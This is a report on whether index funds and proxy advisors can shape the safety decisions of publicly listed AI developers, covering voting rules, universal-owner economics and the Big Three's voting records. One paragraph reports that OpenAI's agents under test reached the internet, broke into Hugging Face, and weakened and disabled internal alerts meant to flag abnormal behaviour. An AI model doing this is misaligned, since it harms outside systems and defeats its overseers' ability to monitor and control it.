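# Proxy advisors, index funds and the safety decisions of public AI developers

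## Who votes at a public AI developer, and on what

Shareholders elect a company's board of directors and give their opinion on a short list of other matters, usually once a year. Six companies that build frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, are now publicly traded and must hold these votes. Index funds hold a large part of the shares in big US companies. An index fund holds every company in a published list in fixed proportions, so its managers cannot sell a company whose conduct they dislike, but they do vote its shares. Many of these managers buy research from proxy advisors, firms that recommend how to vote at company meetings.

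On paper, this gives outside investors some influence over the people who decide whether an AI model is ready for release. How much influence they have depends first on who votes and on what.

### The vote attached to a share

An ordinary share carries one vote, although some companies issue shares with many votes or none, usually to keep founders in charge. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, tells investors that they can express an opinion about a company in two main ways, by voting or by selling their shares. An index fund can do so only by voting.

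State laws require public companies to hold a shareholder meeting every year, according to FINRA's *Prepping for Proxy Season*, a guide from the body that oversees US brokers. Most of these meetings fall between March and June. Microsoft is an exception among the AI developers and usually holds its meeting in December.

Few shareholders attend the meeting in person. Most vote by proxy. *Proxy Statements and Proxy Solicitation*, a handbook chapter by the law firm Perkins Coie, treats a proxy as a power of attorney that authorises someone else, normally the company's management, to vote the shares as the shareholder directs or at that person's discretion. Before the meeting, the company sends shareholders a proxy card and a proxy statement describing each matter to be voted on. When directors are standing for election, the statement must also cover executive pay, according to the SEC's *Annual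 Meetings and Proxy Requirements*. The shareholder marks the card, and the proxy votes accordingly. A large fund manager does this electronically for thousands of companies.

### Which votes bind the company

Shareholders regularly vote on directors, the auditor and executive pay, according to Center Forward's *Shareholder Proxy Process and Proxy Advisors*. They can also add their own resolutions, known as shareholder proposals. A federal regulation, Rule 14a-8, requires a company to include a proposal in its voting materials if the proposal and the shareholder who submitted it meet certain conditions.

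Of these four kinds of item, only the election of directors has real legal force. The yearly vote on pay is advisory under the federal law that created it. The auditor vote usually just ratifies a choice the board has already made. Shareholder proposals are nearly always advisory too, because of state corporate law. Delaware's statute, which governs Anthropic and many other large companies, puts a company's business under its board's direction. Shareholders elect the board but cannot order it to run the business a certain way. A resolution ordering the directors to hold back a model for six months would therefore probably be improper under state law, and Rule 14a-8 would let the company leave it off the ballot.

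Investors get around this by wording their proposals as requests for a report or a policy, which the board can refuse however many votes they win. Lawyers call these proposals precatory. *The 2026 Proxy Season* (Zepralka, Perry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, has raised the possibility that companies could exclude precatory proposals as improper under state law. The SEC is also preparing a proposal to rescind Rule 14a-8, according to *2026 Proxy Season Highlights* (2026), the law firm Cooley's review of the year's votes.

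Director elections are binding because state law gives shareholders the right to choose directors, but voting against a director may not remove them. Under Delaware's default rule, the candidates with the most votes win, so an unopposed candidate needs only one vote. Many large companies instead use a majority standard, under which a sitting director who gets more votes against than for must offer to resign. The rest of the board can usually reject the resignation. The dependable way to remove a director is to run a rival candidate, which rarely happens at companies of this size.

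Directors rarely come close to losing. Cooley tracked meetings in the first half of 2026 across the Russell 3000, an index of roughly the 3,000 largest US listed companies. Directors received 95.4% support on average, and 94.3% at technology companies. Pay packages averaged 92%, but shareholder proposals on governance, such as how a company elects its directors, averaged only 34%, environmental proposals 16% and social proposals 15%. Of the 425 proposals with results available when Zepralka and colleagues wrote, 36 passed, and the overwhelming majority of those concerned governance.

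Given these baselines, a 20% vote against a director is a serious rebuke and a 20% vote for a social proposal is a fairly good showing, though neither changes anything by itself.

Shareholders also cast binding votes on some larger events, such as mergers and changes to the company's charter, but these require more support to pass. Tesla and SpaceX have been discussing a combination, for example, and any deal would need the support of more than half of Tesla's outstanding shares, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla Shareholders Reelect Denholm as SpaceX Deal Terms Stay Unsettled* (2026). An unvoted share therefore counts as a vote against. Such thresholds can defeat even widely supported proposals. Cooley found that management proposals to abolish supermajority requirements averaged 77% support in 2026, but only 57% of them passed.

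### How index funds come to hold votes that savers never cast

A worker who puts retirement savings into a fund that tracks 500 large US companies owns a piece of the fund. The fund owns the shares in Alphabet and Microsoft and the votes attached to them, so neither company sends the worker a proxy card. Diligent, which sells software to company boards, tells savers with workplace retirement accounts that if they have never attended a shareholder meeting, an asset manager or some other proxy represented them there.

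Index funds also buy these companies' shares without judging whether they are good investments. When SpaceX went public in June 2026, funds tracking indexes compiled by MSCI had to buy its shares within ten trading days, according to Tech Times' *SpaceX IPO Opens at $135 on Nasdaq* (2026), which put the assets following those indexes at $5.79 trillion. The research firm Morningstar valued SpaceX at $780 billion, less than half of what the offering price implied. Stock-pickers who agreed with Morningstar could decline to buy, but the index funds could not, and their managers received whatever votes came with the shares.

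Those managers employ stewardship teams. Stewardship is what an investor does with its shares besides trading them, chiefly voting and talking to companies. A team writes a policy on how it will vote on common questions, applies it to the season's ballots, and looks more closely at cases the policy does not settle. It also conducts engagement, which means telling companies what the investor wants in private talks or letters. Funds publish their US votes once a year, in late summer, so outsiders learn how a manager voted only after most meetings are over.

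BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, often called the Big Three, are the largest managers of index funds. Their teams exercise some judgement of their own in how they vote. Cooley looked at their votes on companies' proposals to move their legal home out of Delaware. All three supported Tesla's move to Texas in 2024, but of the proposals to move to Nevada in 2024 and 2025, BlackRock supported 25%, Vanguard 17% and State Street none.

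Proxy advisors sell help to stewardship teams that have thousands of ballots to vote on. The two largest are ISS and Glass Lewis. For each meeting, the client gets a report on the company and a recommendation on every item, and can also buy the software that submits the votes. Investors can pay the advisor to apply their own guidelines or, if they have none, use the advisor's standard guidelines, called the benchmark policy. Items that ISS supports get markedly more votes than items it opposes, but this correlation doesn't show that ISS changes votes, because ISS and the investors may be reacting to the same facts.

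### Which AI developers have public shareholders

As of December 2026 the list looks like this.

| Company | Listed since | Connection to frontier AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | 1986 | Builds its own models; large shareholder in OpenAI |
| Amazon | 1997 | Builds its own models; large investor in Anthropic |
| Alphabet | 2004 | Owns Google, which builds Gemini |
| Meta | 2012 | Builds its own models |
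| SpaceX | June 2026 | Owns the former xAI, which builds Grok |
| Anthropic | 19 November 2026 | Builds Claude |

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, is on the list because of its merger with his AI company, xAI. Musk announced the merger in February 2026, in a deal that valued the combined business at $1.25 trillion (Bloomberg, *Musk’s xAI Merger Poses Bigger Threat to OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026). The AI business took the name SpaceXAI in July (Moon, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*, 2026). Anyone who wants a vote on how Grok's developer behaves therefore has to invest in rockets and satellites as well, and the same board is responsible for all of it. Cars will be added if the Tesla deal goes through, but its terms were still unsettled on 4 December.

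Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its IPO, the most in history, ahead of the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Public shareholders hold a minority of the votes at both companies. Musk can control the outcome of shareholder votes at SpaceX, according to its *S-1/A*. At Anthropic, a founders' company has 50.1% of the votes on general matters and a separate trust can elect most of the board, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Both companies listed too late for most of the 2026 proxy season, so nearly all the evidence on how investors vote at AI developers comes from the other four.

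OpenAI is a large developer that is not yet public. It filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI files confidentially for IPO as AI rivals race to list*, but has since delayed the listing to the first half of 2027. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation*, relays a *Financial Times* report that investor interest is weak and that OpenAI, which set out in September to raise $30 billion, now seeks $20 billion. For now, index funds have no vote at OpenAI and can influence it only indirectly, as shareholders in listed companies that have invested in it, such as Microsoft. If OpenAI lists, index funds would presumably become shareholders within weeks, as they did at SpaceX.

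### What counts as a safety decision

A safety decision is a developer's choice about testing, releasing, securing, restricting or pausing an AI model. For example, a developer might delay a release because tests revealed a dangerous ability that it does not yet know how to contain. It might pay outsiders to test a model before launch, which takes time and means that someone other than the developer knows the results. It might also tighten the security of the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because a thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. This could involve giving fewer employees access to the weights, which would slow the company's research somewhat.

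央广网's *估值下调后，OpenAI将融资目标削减100亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on Bloomberg, describes a recent case at OpenAI. In July OpenAI disclosed that AI agents under test had reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a site that stores models and data. It later found that its agents had weakened and switched off alerts from an internal system meant to flag abnormal behaviour. OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models in September because of intrusions. In October it announced that training had resumed, with internet access blocked until the company judged its safeguards sufficient. Pausing training, resuming it and blocking internet access are safety decisions of a kind that managers make in days or weeks, while shareholders vote at a meeting held once a year.

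Many other AI issues can matter a great deal to investors without being about safety, such as how much electricity a data centre uses, how clean that electricity is, or whether training on copyrighted books exposes the company to lawsuits. As a rough test, a decision is about safety if it changes what a model can do, who can get hold of it, or what the developer knows about its dangers before release.

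Most of what investors call AI proposals are not about safety decisions, which matters when reading the voting record. Zepralka and colleagues counted 20 AI proposals in the 2026 season, up from 18 in 2025 and 12 in 2024. Many asked how a company uses AI in its operations, how the board oversees AI, or what ethical guidelines the company follows. Others dealt with misinformation, data privacy, energy demand, military uses and the effect of automation on workers. Board oversight of AI development is the closest to a safety decision, and some requests about misinformation or military use could lead a company to restrict a model. But the subjects they list do not include testing before release, the timing of a release or the security of model weights.

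### The argument in seven premises

The case for expecting index funds and proxy advisors to change safety decisions depends on all seven premises below, so it can fail even if each one looks sound. If each premise had an 80% chance of holding given the ones before it (an arbitrary figure), all seven would hold about 21% of the time. The answer can also differ between companies. The fifth premise is easy to satisfy at Microsoft, where nobody holds a majority of the votes, and very hard to satisfy at SpaceX. There are also partial shortcuts, such as persuading a company in private, which requires no proposal on the ballot, though the company may listen mainly because of the votes the manager could cast later.

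1. The managers of index funds have a motive: safer AI is worth enough to their funds or their clients to justify the effort and the friction with companies.
2. They hold enough votes, alone or together with investors who tend to vote the same way, to alter the count at a developer's meeting.
3. The law leaves them free to use those votes, and their private talks with companies, for this purpose.
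4. The ballot contains an item that bears on safety, either a shareholder proposal or the election of a director whom investors hold responsible.
5. Their votes carry weight against the controller, meaning a person or group with more than half of the votes, wherever a developer has one.
6. The board responds to the result, even where the vote is only advisory.
7. The board's response changes a safety decision, so that the company tests, releases, secures, restricts or pauses a model differently than it would otherwise have done.

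## Why an index fund might want safer AI

A fund that tracks the whole US stock market owns shares in AI developers and in the banks, utilities, hospitals and shops that a serious AI accident could damage. If a developer skimps on safety and causes such an accident, a founder whose wealth is all in that company can lose only that stake, while the fund can lose money on nearly everything it holds. Investors this diversified are called universal owners, and they lose money when one company they own harms the others.

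On this view, index funds should want safer AI for purely financial reasons. Legal scholars developed the argument in work on climate change and banking, and most of the objections to it come from that work too. Some of these objections are weaker when applied to AI, and others are much stronger.

### The universal-owner argument

*Systematic Stewardship* (Gordon, 2022) starts from modern portfolio theory, the set of ideas behind index funds. Investors want high returns and low risk. By holding many companies, they can remove idiosyncratic risk, the kind that affects a single company, because one company's bad luck has little effect on a portfolio of thousands. They can't remove systematic risk this way, because it affects most companies at once.

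An index fund gains little from making one company better run. If Burger King improves, it will mostly take customers from McDonald's, and the fund owns both. But the fund does gain if a market-wide disaster becomes less likely. Gordon suggests that index funds concentrate on climate change, financial crises and, more tentatively, social instability.

A large bank is the closest of Gordon's examples to an AI developer whose model causes a catastrophe, because in both cases a single company can harm the whole market. The failure of Lehman Brothers in 2008 hurt companies across the market, so an investor who owned the market had reason to want Lehman to take fewer risks, even if that reduced Lehman's profits. Gordon concedes that the link between one company's conduct and the whole portfolio is weaker for oil companies, since no single one can set off a climate disaster.

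In *Externalities and the Common Owner*, Condon (2021) argues that a diversified owner gains from curbing a company's harmful activity if the owner's share of the cost is smaller than its share of the benefit to the whole portfolio. In Condon's example, BlackRock forces Exxon and Chevron to cut their emissions by 40%, both share prices fall by 20%, and BlackRock loses $6.3 billion. Using an economic model of climate change, Condon estimates that the cut would spare BlackRock's portfolio $9.7 billion of damage, for a net gain of $3.4 billion.

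The same reasoning applies to AI only if an accident at one developer could damage many other companies. A safety measure must make such an accident less likely, without rivals undoing the improvement, and must cost the fund less than the loss it can expect to avoid. The fund's manager, whose interests differ from its investors', must also have a reason to act and be legally free to do so.

Some large investors think this way. *The Limits of Portfolio Primacy* (Tallarita, 2023), an article mostly critical of the theory, reports that in 2017 the head of Japan's Government Pension Fund said the fund's returns depended mainly on the market as a whole, and that it would hire social and environmental experts to try to improve them. Federated Hermes' *Stewardship 2026 Outlook* (2025) names AI among the year's main issues and urges universal owners to help shape public policy. *The Pope has moral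 power but won't set the global agenda* (Friedman, 2026) goes further, arguing that where states cannot agree, only large, diversified asset owners can impose the constraints AI needs.

The idea is still new in AI policy. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Role of Investors in AI Governance* (2026) draws on roundtables with 62 institutional investors and on 60 interviews. The group organised these because the field was paying little attention to investors. Statements of principle are also easy to make, so it helps to work out what an investor would have to believe to expect a safety measure to pay for itself.

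### The break-even calculation

Take a developer worth $4 trillion in a stock market worth $64 trillion. A safety measure, such as a longer period of testing, costs the developer 1% of its value, or $40 billion. An AI accident would destroy 20% of the other $60 trillion, or $12 trillion. These figures are only illustrative. An investor who owns the same percentage of every company gains from the measure if

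reduction in the chance of the accident × $12 trillion > $40 billion,

which requires a reduction of more than 0.33 percentage points. The size of the investor's stake drops out because it multiplies both sides. In general, the break-even reduction is the cost of the measure divided by the loss from the accident.

| Change to the example | Cost of the measure | Loss from the accident | Break-even reduction (percentage points) |
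| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | $40 billion | $12 trillion | 0.33 |
| Measure costs 5% of the developer's value | $200 billion | $12 trillion | 1.67 |
| Accident destroys 5% of the rest of the market | $40 billion | $3 trillion | 1.33 |
| Accident destroys 50% of the rest of the market | $40 billion | $30 trillion | 0.13 |
| Accident happens in ten years, discounted at 7% a year | $40 billion | $6.1 trillion | 0.66 |
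| All developers, together worth $16 trillion, bear the 1% cost | $160 billion | $9.6 trillion | 1.67 |

How difficult it is to achieve a 0.33-point reduction depends on how likely the accident was without the measure. If an investor puts the chance at 10%, the measure needs to remove only a thirtieth of the risk, but at 1% it needs to remove a third. An investor who puts the chance at 0.1% should oppose the measure even if it works perfectly, since removing the whole risk would be worth only $12 billion. Two funds with identical portfolios can therefore apply the universal-owner argument correctly and still vote in opposite ways because they estimate the risk differently.

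A measure at one developer also doesn't directly reduce the risk of accidents at the others. Suppose six developers contribute equally to a 3% chance of an accident. Each accounts for about half a percentage point, so the measure would have to remove two-thirds of the risk from the developer that adopts it. That is a lot to expect from a few more weeks of testing, though perhaps not from a measure that stops a dangerous model from getting out at all.

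The example has so far left out the developer's own losses. If the accident also wiped out the developer, the market would lose $16 trillion, and the risk reduction at which the universal owner breaks even would fall to 0.25 percentage points. But a founder with everything invested in the company would also want the measure if it cut the risk by more than 1 point, because its $40 billion cost is 1% of the company's $4 trillion value. Universal ownership therefore makes a difference only for measures that cut the risk by between 0.25 and 1 point, since the company should adopt more effective ones in its own interest.

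The range is much wider if the developer would survive the accident. If it would lose only a quarter of its value, the founder's break-even point rises to 4 points, while the universal owner's is still only about 0.31. So the argument matters most for accidents whose costs fall mainly on other companies.

The discount rate matters less for AI safety than for climate change because the harm could come sooner. Tallarita points out that experts usually discount future climate damage at 1% to 3% a year, but that the stock market's rate is 7% or more. At a 2% rate, a fund that owned 1% of the world economy would pay up to $809 million in 2023 for a $1 trillion benefit in 2150. At 7%, it would pay no more than $2 million. For an AI accident ten years away, a 7% rate only doubles the break-even point.

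### Problems particular to AI

AI developers make up a much larger part of the index than oil companies do. Exxon accounted for less than 0.5% of BlackRock's $3.6 trillion portfolio of US shares in 2021 (Kahan and Rock, *Systemic Stewardship with Tradeoffs*, 2023), so even a steep fall in its price would barely have changed the portfolio's value. The "Magnificent Seven" technology companies made up roughly 35% of the S&P 500 in May 2026, up from around 12% a decade earlier, according to Universal Asset Owners' *What a Universal Owner Actually Owns When It Owns AI* (2026). That figure includes Apple, Nvidia and Tesla, so the combined weight of the four developers, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, is smaller, but it is still many times Exxon's.

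This makes sector-wide measures expensive for an index fund. In the last row of the table, where developers make up a quarter of the market, a measure that costs each of them 1% has to cut the risk by 1.67 percentage points to break even. A slowdown that took 10% off their combined value would cost $1.6 trillion and would have to cut the risk by about 17 points. Only an investor who already thought a catastrophe quite likely could justify that on financial grounds. An index fund also shares in the profits if AI goes well, so it has much more reason to want cheap precautions than a long pause.

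Competition is another difficulty. Kahan and Rock show that BlackRock loses money in Condon's example if other oil producers offset more than about 35% of the reduction in emissions. They cite an estimate that producers elsewhere would replace around half of any cut. At that rate, BlackRock's $4.85 billion gain would not cover its $6.3 billion loss.

Something similar could happen with AI, because OpenAI is still private and US index funds have little influence over developers in China. If a listed developer delays a model and its customers move to a less careful rival outside the portfolio, the fund loses the business and gets little safety in return. The overall risk could rise. If the customers move from Microsoft to Alphabet instead, most of the lost business stays in the portfolio, and the measure costs the fund much less than $40 billion. Whether the measure is still worth taking depends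 on how careful Alphabet is.

Some measures give rivals less chance to benefit. Kahan and Rock use the example of energy-efficient windows in Exxon's offices, which would cost Exxon money without giving other companies a reason to pump more oil. Better security for model weights is fairly similar. It costs money and may slow research, but it doesn't send customers elsewhere the way a delayed release does, and it makes the model harder for rivals to steal.

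Investors also have no good way to measure the risk. Condon could use an established, if rough, climate model, but nobody has a comparably accepted model of AI accidents, let alone one accurate to a third of a percentage point. Kahan and Rock offer a partial solution, because if a measure costs the company nothing or pays for itself, the owner needs to know only that it reduces the risk, not by how much. This again leads to modest requests, as does Gordon's proposal that index funds start by supporting disclosure, which helps investors judge the risk before they decide on anything more expensive.

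A portfolio cannot lose more than it is worth, so shareholders' losses can understate the harm from the worst accidents. If an accident would destroy all $60 trillion of the other companies' value, a $40 billion safety measure would break even for shareholders if it cut the risk by 0.067 percentage points, however many people the accident would kill. Suppose society valued the loss at $600 trillion. A measure that cut the risk by 0.01 points would then be worth $60 billion to society but only $6 billion to shareholders, who would reject it at a price of $40 billion.

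Gordon accepts that asset managers have too little incentive to prevent a systemic disaster, because the harm to society far exceeds the portfolio's losses. The financial crisis roughly halved the S&P 500. The index later recovered fully, but people whose careers the crisis disrupted could not recover their losses so easily. The gap is larger still in Condon's example. Gordon reports that the emissions cut would save BlackRock's portfolio $9.7 billion but would be worth $913 billion to society, nearly a hundred times as much.

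Many smaller harms don't affect an index fund's returns if they fall on people and leave large companies unharmed. Tallarita argues that index funds following this logic would support policies that protected big companies at consumers' expense. By the same reasoning, AI that put many people out of work while raising profits would be good for an index portfolio. Tallarita also worries that public faith in index funds could weaken support for regulation. Relying on index funds instead of regulation would be a mistake with AI, because shareholders' losses leave out much of the harm it could cause.

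### What the manager gains

The gains described so far go to the fund's investors. The manager, who casts the votes, receives only a fee, and index-fund fees are tiny. At a fee of 0.03%, adding $1 billion to clients' holdings earns the manager $300,000 a year.

In the example, suppose a manager's clients own 5% of every company and the measure cuts the risk by one percentage point. The clients can expect to gain $6 billion and lose $2 billion, a net gain of $4 billion. The manager's share of that is $1.2 million a year, enough to pay for a few specialists. The manager has to weigh this against the downside of annoying a very large company, which may also be choosing someone to run its employees' retirement plan.

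Competing index funds would get the same gain from a manager's stewardship without paying for it, so a manager who spends more on stewardship has higher costs than its rivals and no better returns. In *Index Funds and the Future of Corporate Governance*, Bebchuk and Hirst (2019) conclude that index managers have strong incentives to spend too little on stewardship and to defer too much to company executives. They find that the managers' actual stewardship is broadly consistent with this.

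Kahan and Rock are pessimistic about universal owners in general but less so on this point. They think the largest managers hold so much that even a small rise in fees can be meaningful, and that these managers have much stronger incentives than executives or undiversified shareholders to limit harm to other companies. Acting can also cost little, because the manager already has staff who vote on thousands of ballots.

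Gordon therefore expects index managers to respond to other investors' initiatives and rarely to launch their own. A specialist campaigner would study the company and write the proposal, and the index manager would decide whether to support it. This answers much of the objection about cost, but the index fund then depends on someone else to propose the right thing. Gordon also thinks a reputation for this kind of stewardship could attract clients, a benefit the manager would not have to share with its competitors.

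The legal scholar Dorothy Lund has argued that index managers shouldn't vote at all, because they have so little reason to study the companies they own. Gordon agrees with part of her diagnosis, saying that index funds vote in "structural ignorance" because they buy without research. Some of Lund's critics reply that the same managers usually run actively managed funds too, whose analysts could advise on the index funds' votes. Gordon doubts that this works for Vanguard, which runs mostly index funds, or for BlackRock, which has been replacing stock-pickers with quantitative methods.

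A better reply is that the strength of the objection depends on what the vote is about. An index manager is poorly placed to judge whether Alphabet should buy a particular start-up, and the answer would hardly affect the fund. But the manager has more reason than a founder to care about damage Alphabet might do to other companies. Taking away index funds' votes would give more weight to shareholders with concentrated stakes, who have less reason to care about that damage. Still, a manager may want safer AI and be unable to tell a useful test from a useless one.

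### Sacrificing one holding for the rest

Ordinary shareholders generally have no fiduciary duty, or legal obligation to act in another's interest, to the company or to each other. Kahan and Rock cite a Delaware ruling that shareholders may vote in their own interest, so a universal owner can support a measure that hurts a developer but helps the rest of its portfolio. The harder questions concern the directors who would carry out the measure and the manager who votes on behalf of clients.

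In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, a case about Meta, the plaintiff argued that directors owe duties to shareholders as diversified investors. Directors would then have to run the company for the good of the economy as a whole (Morris James, 2024). The judge instead upheld the standard Delaware view that directors owe duties to shareholders as investors in that particular corporation (Laster, 2024). Index funds therefore cannot expect a Delaware court to make a developer's board protect their other holdings.

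It is less clear whether a board may protect its shareholders' other investments. Kahan and Rock think that seriously sacrificing the company's own value to do so would conflict with the law's focus on the single company. They point to the takeover of Revlon, whose board accepted a bid that protected the value of certain notes. Most Revlon shareholders had recently received these notes in exchange for some of their shares, so they probably stood to benefit. The court still held that the board should not have counted that benefit, because the shareholders would receive it as noteholders.

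In his reply, also titled *Systematic Stewardship* (2023), Gordon points out that courts already let boards favour one kind of shareholder. In one case, the oil company Sinclair had a subsidiary pay out large dividends, which left the subsidiary short of cash for its own exploration. The Delaware Supreme Court allowed this because the other shareholders received their share of the dividends. Gordon asks why a board that may accommodate a controlling shareholder in this way may not also accommodate a majority of diversified investors. He adds that shareholders who dislike the result can vote the directors out.

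This dispute may matter less for AI than it first appears. A catastrophe would usually hurt the developer responsible, so its board can honestly defend most precautions as good for the company, and courts rarely second-guess such business judgements. A measure that helped only the fund's other holdings would be harder to defend, but a critic would have trouble proving that it didn't help the developer when nobody can measure the risk well. Kahan and Rock doubt that companies can disguise large sacrifices as good for the company. They are probably right about a year-long halt to development, but less likely to be right about a few more weeks of testing.

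The manager's duties to clients are a harder problem, because one firm runs many funds. A technology fund might have 30% of its money in the $4 trillion developer and the rest in companies that would lose 20% of their value in the accident. The safety measure would cost this fund 0.3% of its value and protect it against a 14% loss, so to break even it must cut the risk of the accident by about 2.1 percentage points, compared with 0.33 for the fund that holds the whole market. If the measure cuts the risk by 1 point, the manager's clients in the whole-market fund should want it and those in the technology fund should not.

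Tallarita tested this conflict with the 20 BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street index funds with the largest holdings in Exxon. Under plausible assumptions, many would lose money from a climate measure that hurt oil companies but helped the market overall. In *Fiduciary Deadlock*, Tallarita argues that such conflicts, together with the duties that executives and controllers owe to other shareholders, will defeat any ambitious attempt to put the portfolio first.

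A manager could vote each fund's shares separately, but that would split its influence, and Condon notes that managers usually vote all their funds the same way. Managers can avoid most of the conflict between their funds by supporting only measures that they can also defend as good for the developer. According to Condon, many pension funds have more freedom because they pay all their members from a single pool and so have no technology fund to protect. These pension funds may be willing to press developers harder than index managers are, but they have fewer votes.

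## How much voting power the largest index managers have and how they use it

Vanguard, BlackRock and State Street together hold about a fifth of Alphabet's publicly traded shares but less than a tenth of the votes. The traded shares are Class A, with one vote each, and Class C, with none. The founders and a few others hold untraded Class B shares, which carry ten votes each. Alphabet's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026) lists BlackRock with 6.1% of the Class A shares and 2.5% of all votes, which makes it the largest outside holder that the company discloses.

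BlackRock's real share is probably higher, because Alphabet took the figure from a filing that BlackRock made in February 2024. Vanguard holds even more, but it dropped off Alphabet's list after it reorganised in January 2026, and its units now report their holdings separately. PortfolioSavvy's *Security Snapshot*, which compiles managers' quarterly filings, shows that Vanguard held 529 million Class A shares and BlackRock 442 million at the end of 2025. Blarkad's *Alphabet Inc*, a similar compilation, lists 430 million shares for State Street, but that number seems to include both Class A and Class C. If so, about 222 million of them would carry votes.

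| Manager | Share of Class A | Share of all Alphabet votes | Share of the outside vote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vanguard | 9.1% | 3.7% | 13% |
| BlackRock | 7.6% | 3.1% | 11% |
| State Street (estimate) | 3.8% | 1.6% | 6% |
| All three | 20.5% | 8.4% | 30% |

The outside vote means the votes cast by shareholders other than the controller and company insiders. The managers' share of it is larger than their share of Class A because many small shareholders never vote. In June 2026 shareholders cast 12.4 billion of Alphabet's 14.2 billion votes on each shareholder proposal, according to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis of the company's filings. If every Class B share voted, the Class A holders cast only about 4 billion of their 5.8 billion votes, or 69%. Index managers vote nearly everything they hold, so a fifth of the shares gives them about 30% of the outside vote.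 (This slightly overstates their power, since some clients keep the right to vote. In its 2024 filing BlackRock had sole power to vote 90% of its Alphabet shares.)

Bebchuk and Hirst estimated that in 2017 the Big Three held about 20% of the average S&P 500 company's shares and cast about 25% of the votes.

An index fund buys companies in proportion to their size, so its manager holds a similar fraction of the traded shares of each. Judging by their stakes in Alphabet, Vanguard should have around 9% of the votes at Microsoft, BlackRock 7% or 8%, and State Street about 4%. The figures should be similar or a little lower at Amazon and Nvidia (the main supplier of AI chips), whose founders still own large stakes. Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia give each share one vote. Meta has a class of shares with extra votes, so the managers have much less say there than the size of their stakes would suggest.

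The Big Three have the least voting power at SpaceX. The $75 billion of shares it sold in June came to less than 5% of the company at the offering price. If the Big Three bought a fifth of those shares, they started with under 1% of the company and an even smaller share of the votes.

Stakes of this size can decide a close vote at a company without a controlling shareholder. In December 2024, 36% of votes at Microsoft favoured a report on where the company gets the data for its AI. Neither Vanguard nor State Street backed the proposal, according to *Investor Views on AI Oversight* (Stewart and Meng, 2025), a study for the research firm Morningstar. The two probably cast about 16% of the votes, so it might have passed if both had switched sides. At Alphabet, by contrast, a request for a report on AI data won 12% in June 2026. If all three managers opposed it and had switched, it would still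 have reached only about 22%.

### What their policies say about AI

None of the 25 largest US asset managers mentions AI in its voting policy, according to Majority Action's *AI Stewardship in Motion* (2026), a brief from a group that campaigns for investors to use their votes. The Big Three therefore handle AI under their general rules about boards and risk.

Vanguard's *Global Proxy Voting Policy* (2026) has a section on board oversight of strategy and risk. Its *2025 Investment Stewardship Annual Report* says boards should monitor material risks and have plans to reduce them, and it lists AI among the emerging risks that boards discussed with Vanguard that year. The report also says Vanguard's team did not "seek to influence or direct the strategic or operational decisions" of companies. The date of a model's release is surely an operational decision, so on a plain reading Vanguard may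 ask whether a board receives reports on dangerous capabilities, but it will not tell a developer to delay a release.

BlackRock takes much the same position. Its *2026 Global Voting Spotlight* (2026) says that it does not direct business strategy or support proposals that "seek to micromanage companies". It files no shareholder proposals, nominates no directors and does not disclose its votes until the meeting. *BlackRock's 2026 Proxy Voting Guidelines* (2026), a summary for corporate lawyers, adds that BlackRock now states explicitly that it does not talk to companies with the aim or effect of "changing or influencing control".

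Neither policy prevents a manager from voting against directors who neglect a risk. According to Governance Intelligence's *Material focus*, BlackRock's 2026 guidelines show a greater readiness to do so when a company still discloses too little after repeated talks. In one example BlackRock gives, it declined in 2025 to approve the board's conduct at Eregli, a Turkish steel company, because it could not see how the board handled climate risk. Eregli then published more, and BlackRock voted in favour in 2026. BlackRock could treat an AI developer the same way, but its four main reasons for opposing directors in the year to June 2026 were lack of independence, pay, the make-up of the board and directors with too many other jobs.

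The number of votes also limits how closely anyone can look at a developer. BlackRock's index stewardship team has a little over 60 people. That year they voted on 154,110 items at 12,296 companies, or about 2,500 items each, and held 2,642 meetings with companies.

### How they have voted

Stewart and Meng examined 15 AI proposals that went to a vote at US companies between December 2023 and February 2025. Twelve of them were at Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft. BlackRock supported one of the 15, and Vanguard and State Street supported none. Average support was 30% among 20 US managers and 77% among 15 European managers. Of the US managers, Fidelity, MFS and Principal each supported more than 70% of the proposals.

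When managers in the study explained a vote against an AI proposal, they usually said the company already did enough, and none said that AI was immaterial. In 2024, BlackRock opposed a proposal to make Alphabet's audit committee formally responsible for overseeing AI, on the grounds that Alphabet "already has policies in place to address these issues". Vanguard explained in more detail why it voted against a 2025 proposal asking Apple for a report on the ethics of its AI data. Its team had talked to executives and an independent director about how the board oversaw AI. The team then read Apple's published material, which had grown a good deal during 2024, and decided that this material already covered most of what the proposal requested.

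The managers' other common objection is that a proposal is too prescriptive. Together, the two objections make it hard for a request on AI safety to succeed. The large developers publish a lot about safety, so a general request will probably overlap with something they have already published. A request for a particular test or a minimum delay, however, tells management what to do. To win the managers' support, a proposal would need to identify a specific gap in a company's disclosures and let the company decide how to fill it.

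The largest index managers treat AI proposals the same way they treat most environmental and social ones. *Divergent Mandates* (Khaliq and Smith, 2026) uses Form N-PX, the yearly filing in which US funds report their votes, to compare managers. Some of its figures, for July 2024 to June 2025, are below.

| Manager | Support for environmental proposals | Support for social proposals | Votes against directors |
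| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vanguard | 0% | 0% | 3.4% |
| BlackRock | 3.0% | 2.6% | 3.1% |
| State Street | 8.2% | 12.9% | 10.7% |
| Geode (runs Fidelity's index funds) | 2.9% | 2.2% | 4.9% |
| Northern Trust | 32.8% | 33.1% | 6.6% |
| Nuveen | 47.8% | 31.0% | 11.7% |

Indexing alone doesn't explain these votes, because Northern Trust also runs a lot of index money and backed about a third of the proposals. The Big Three's size may matter more, because it exposes them to more political pressure. Majority Action blames the caution of US managers on hostile politicians, narrow readings of their duty to clients and the lack of federal AI rules.

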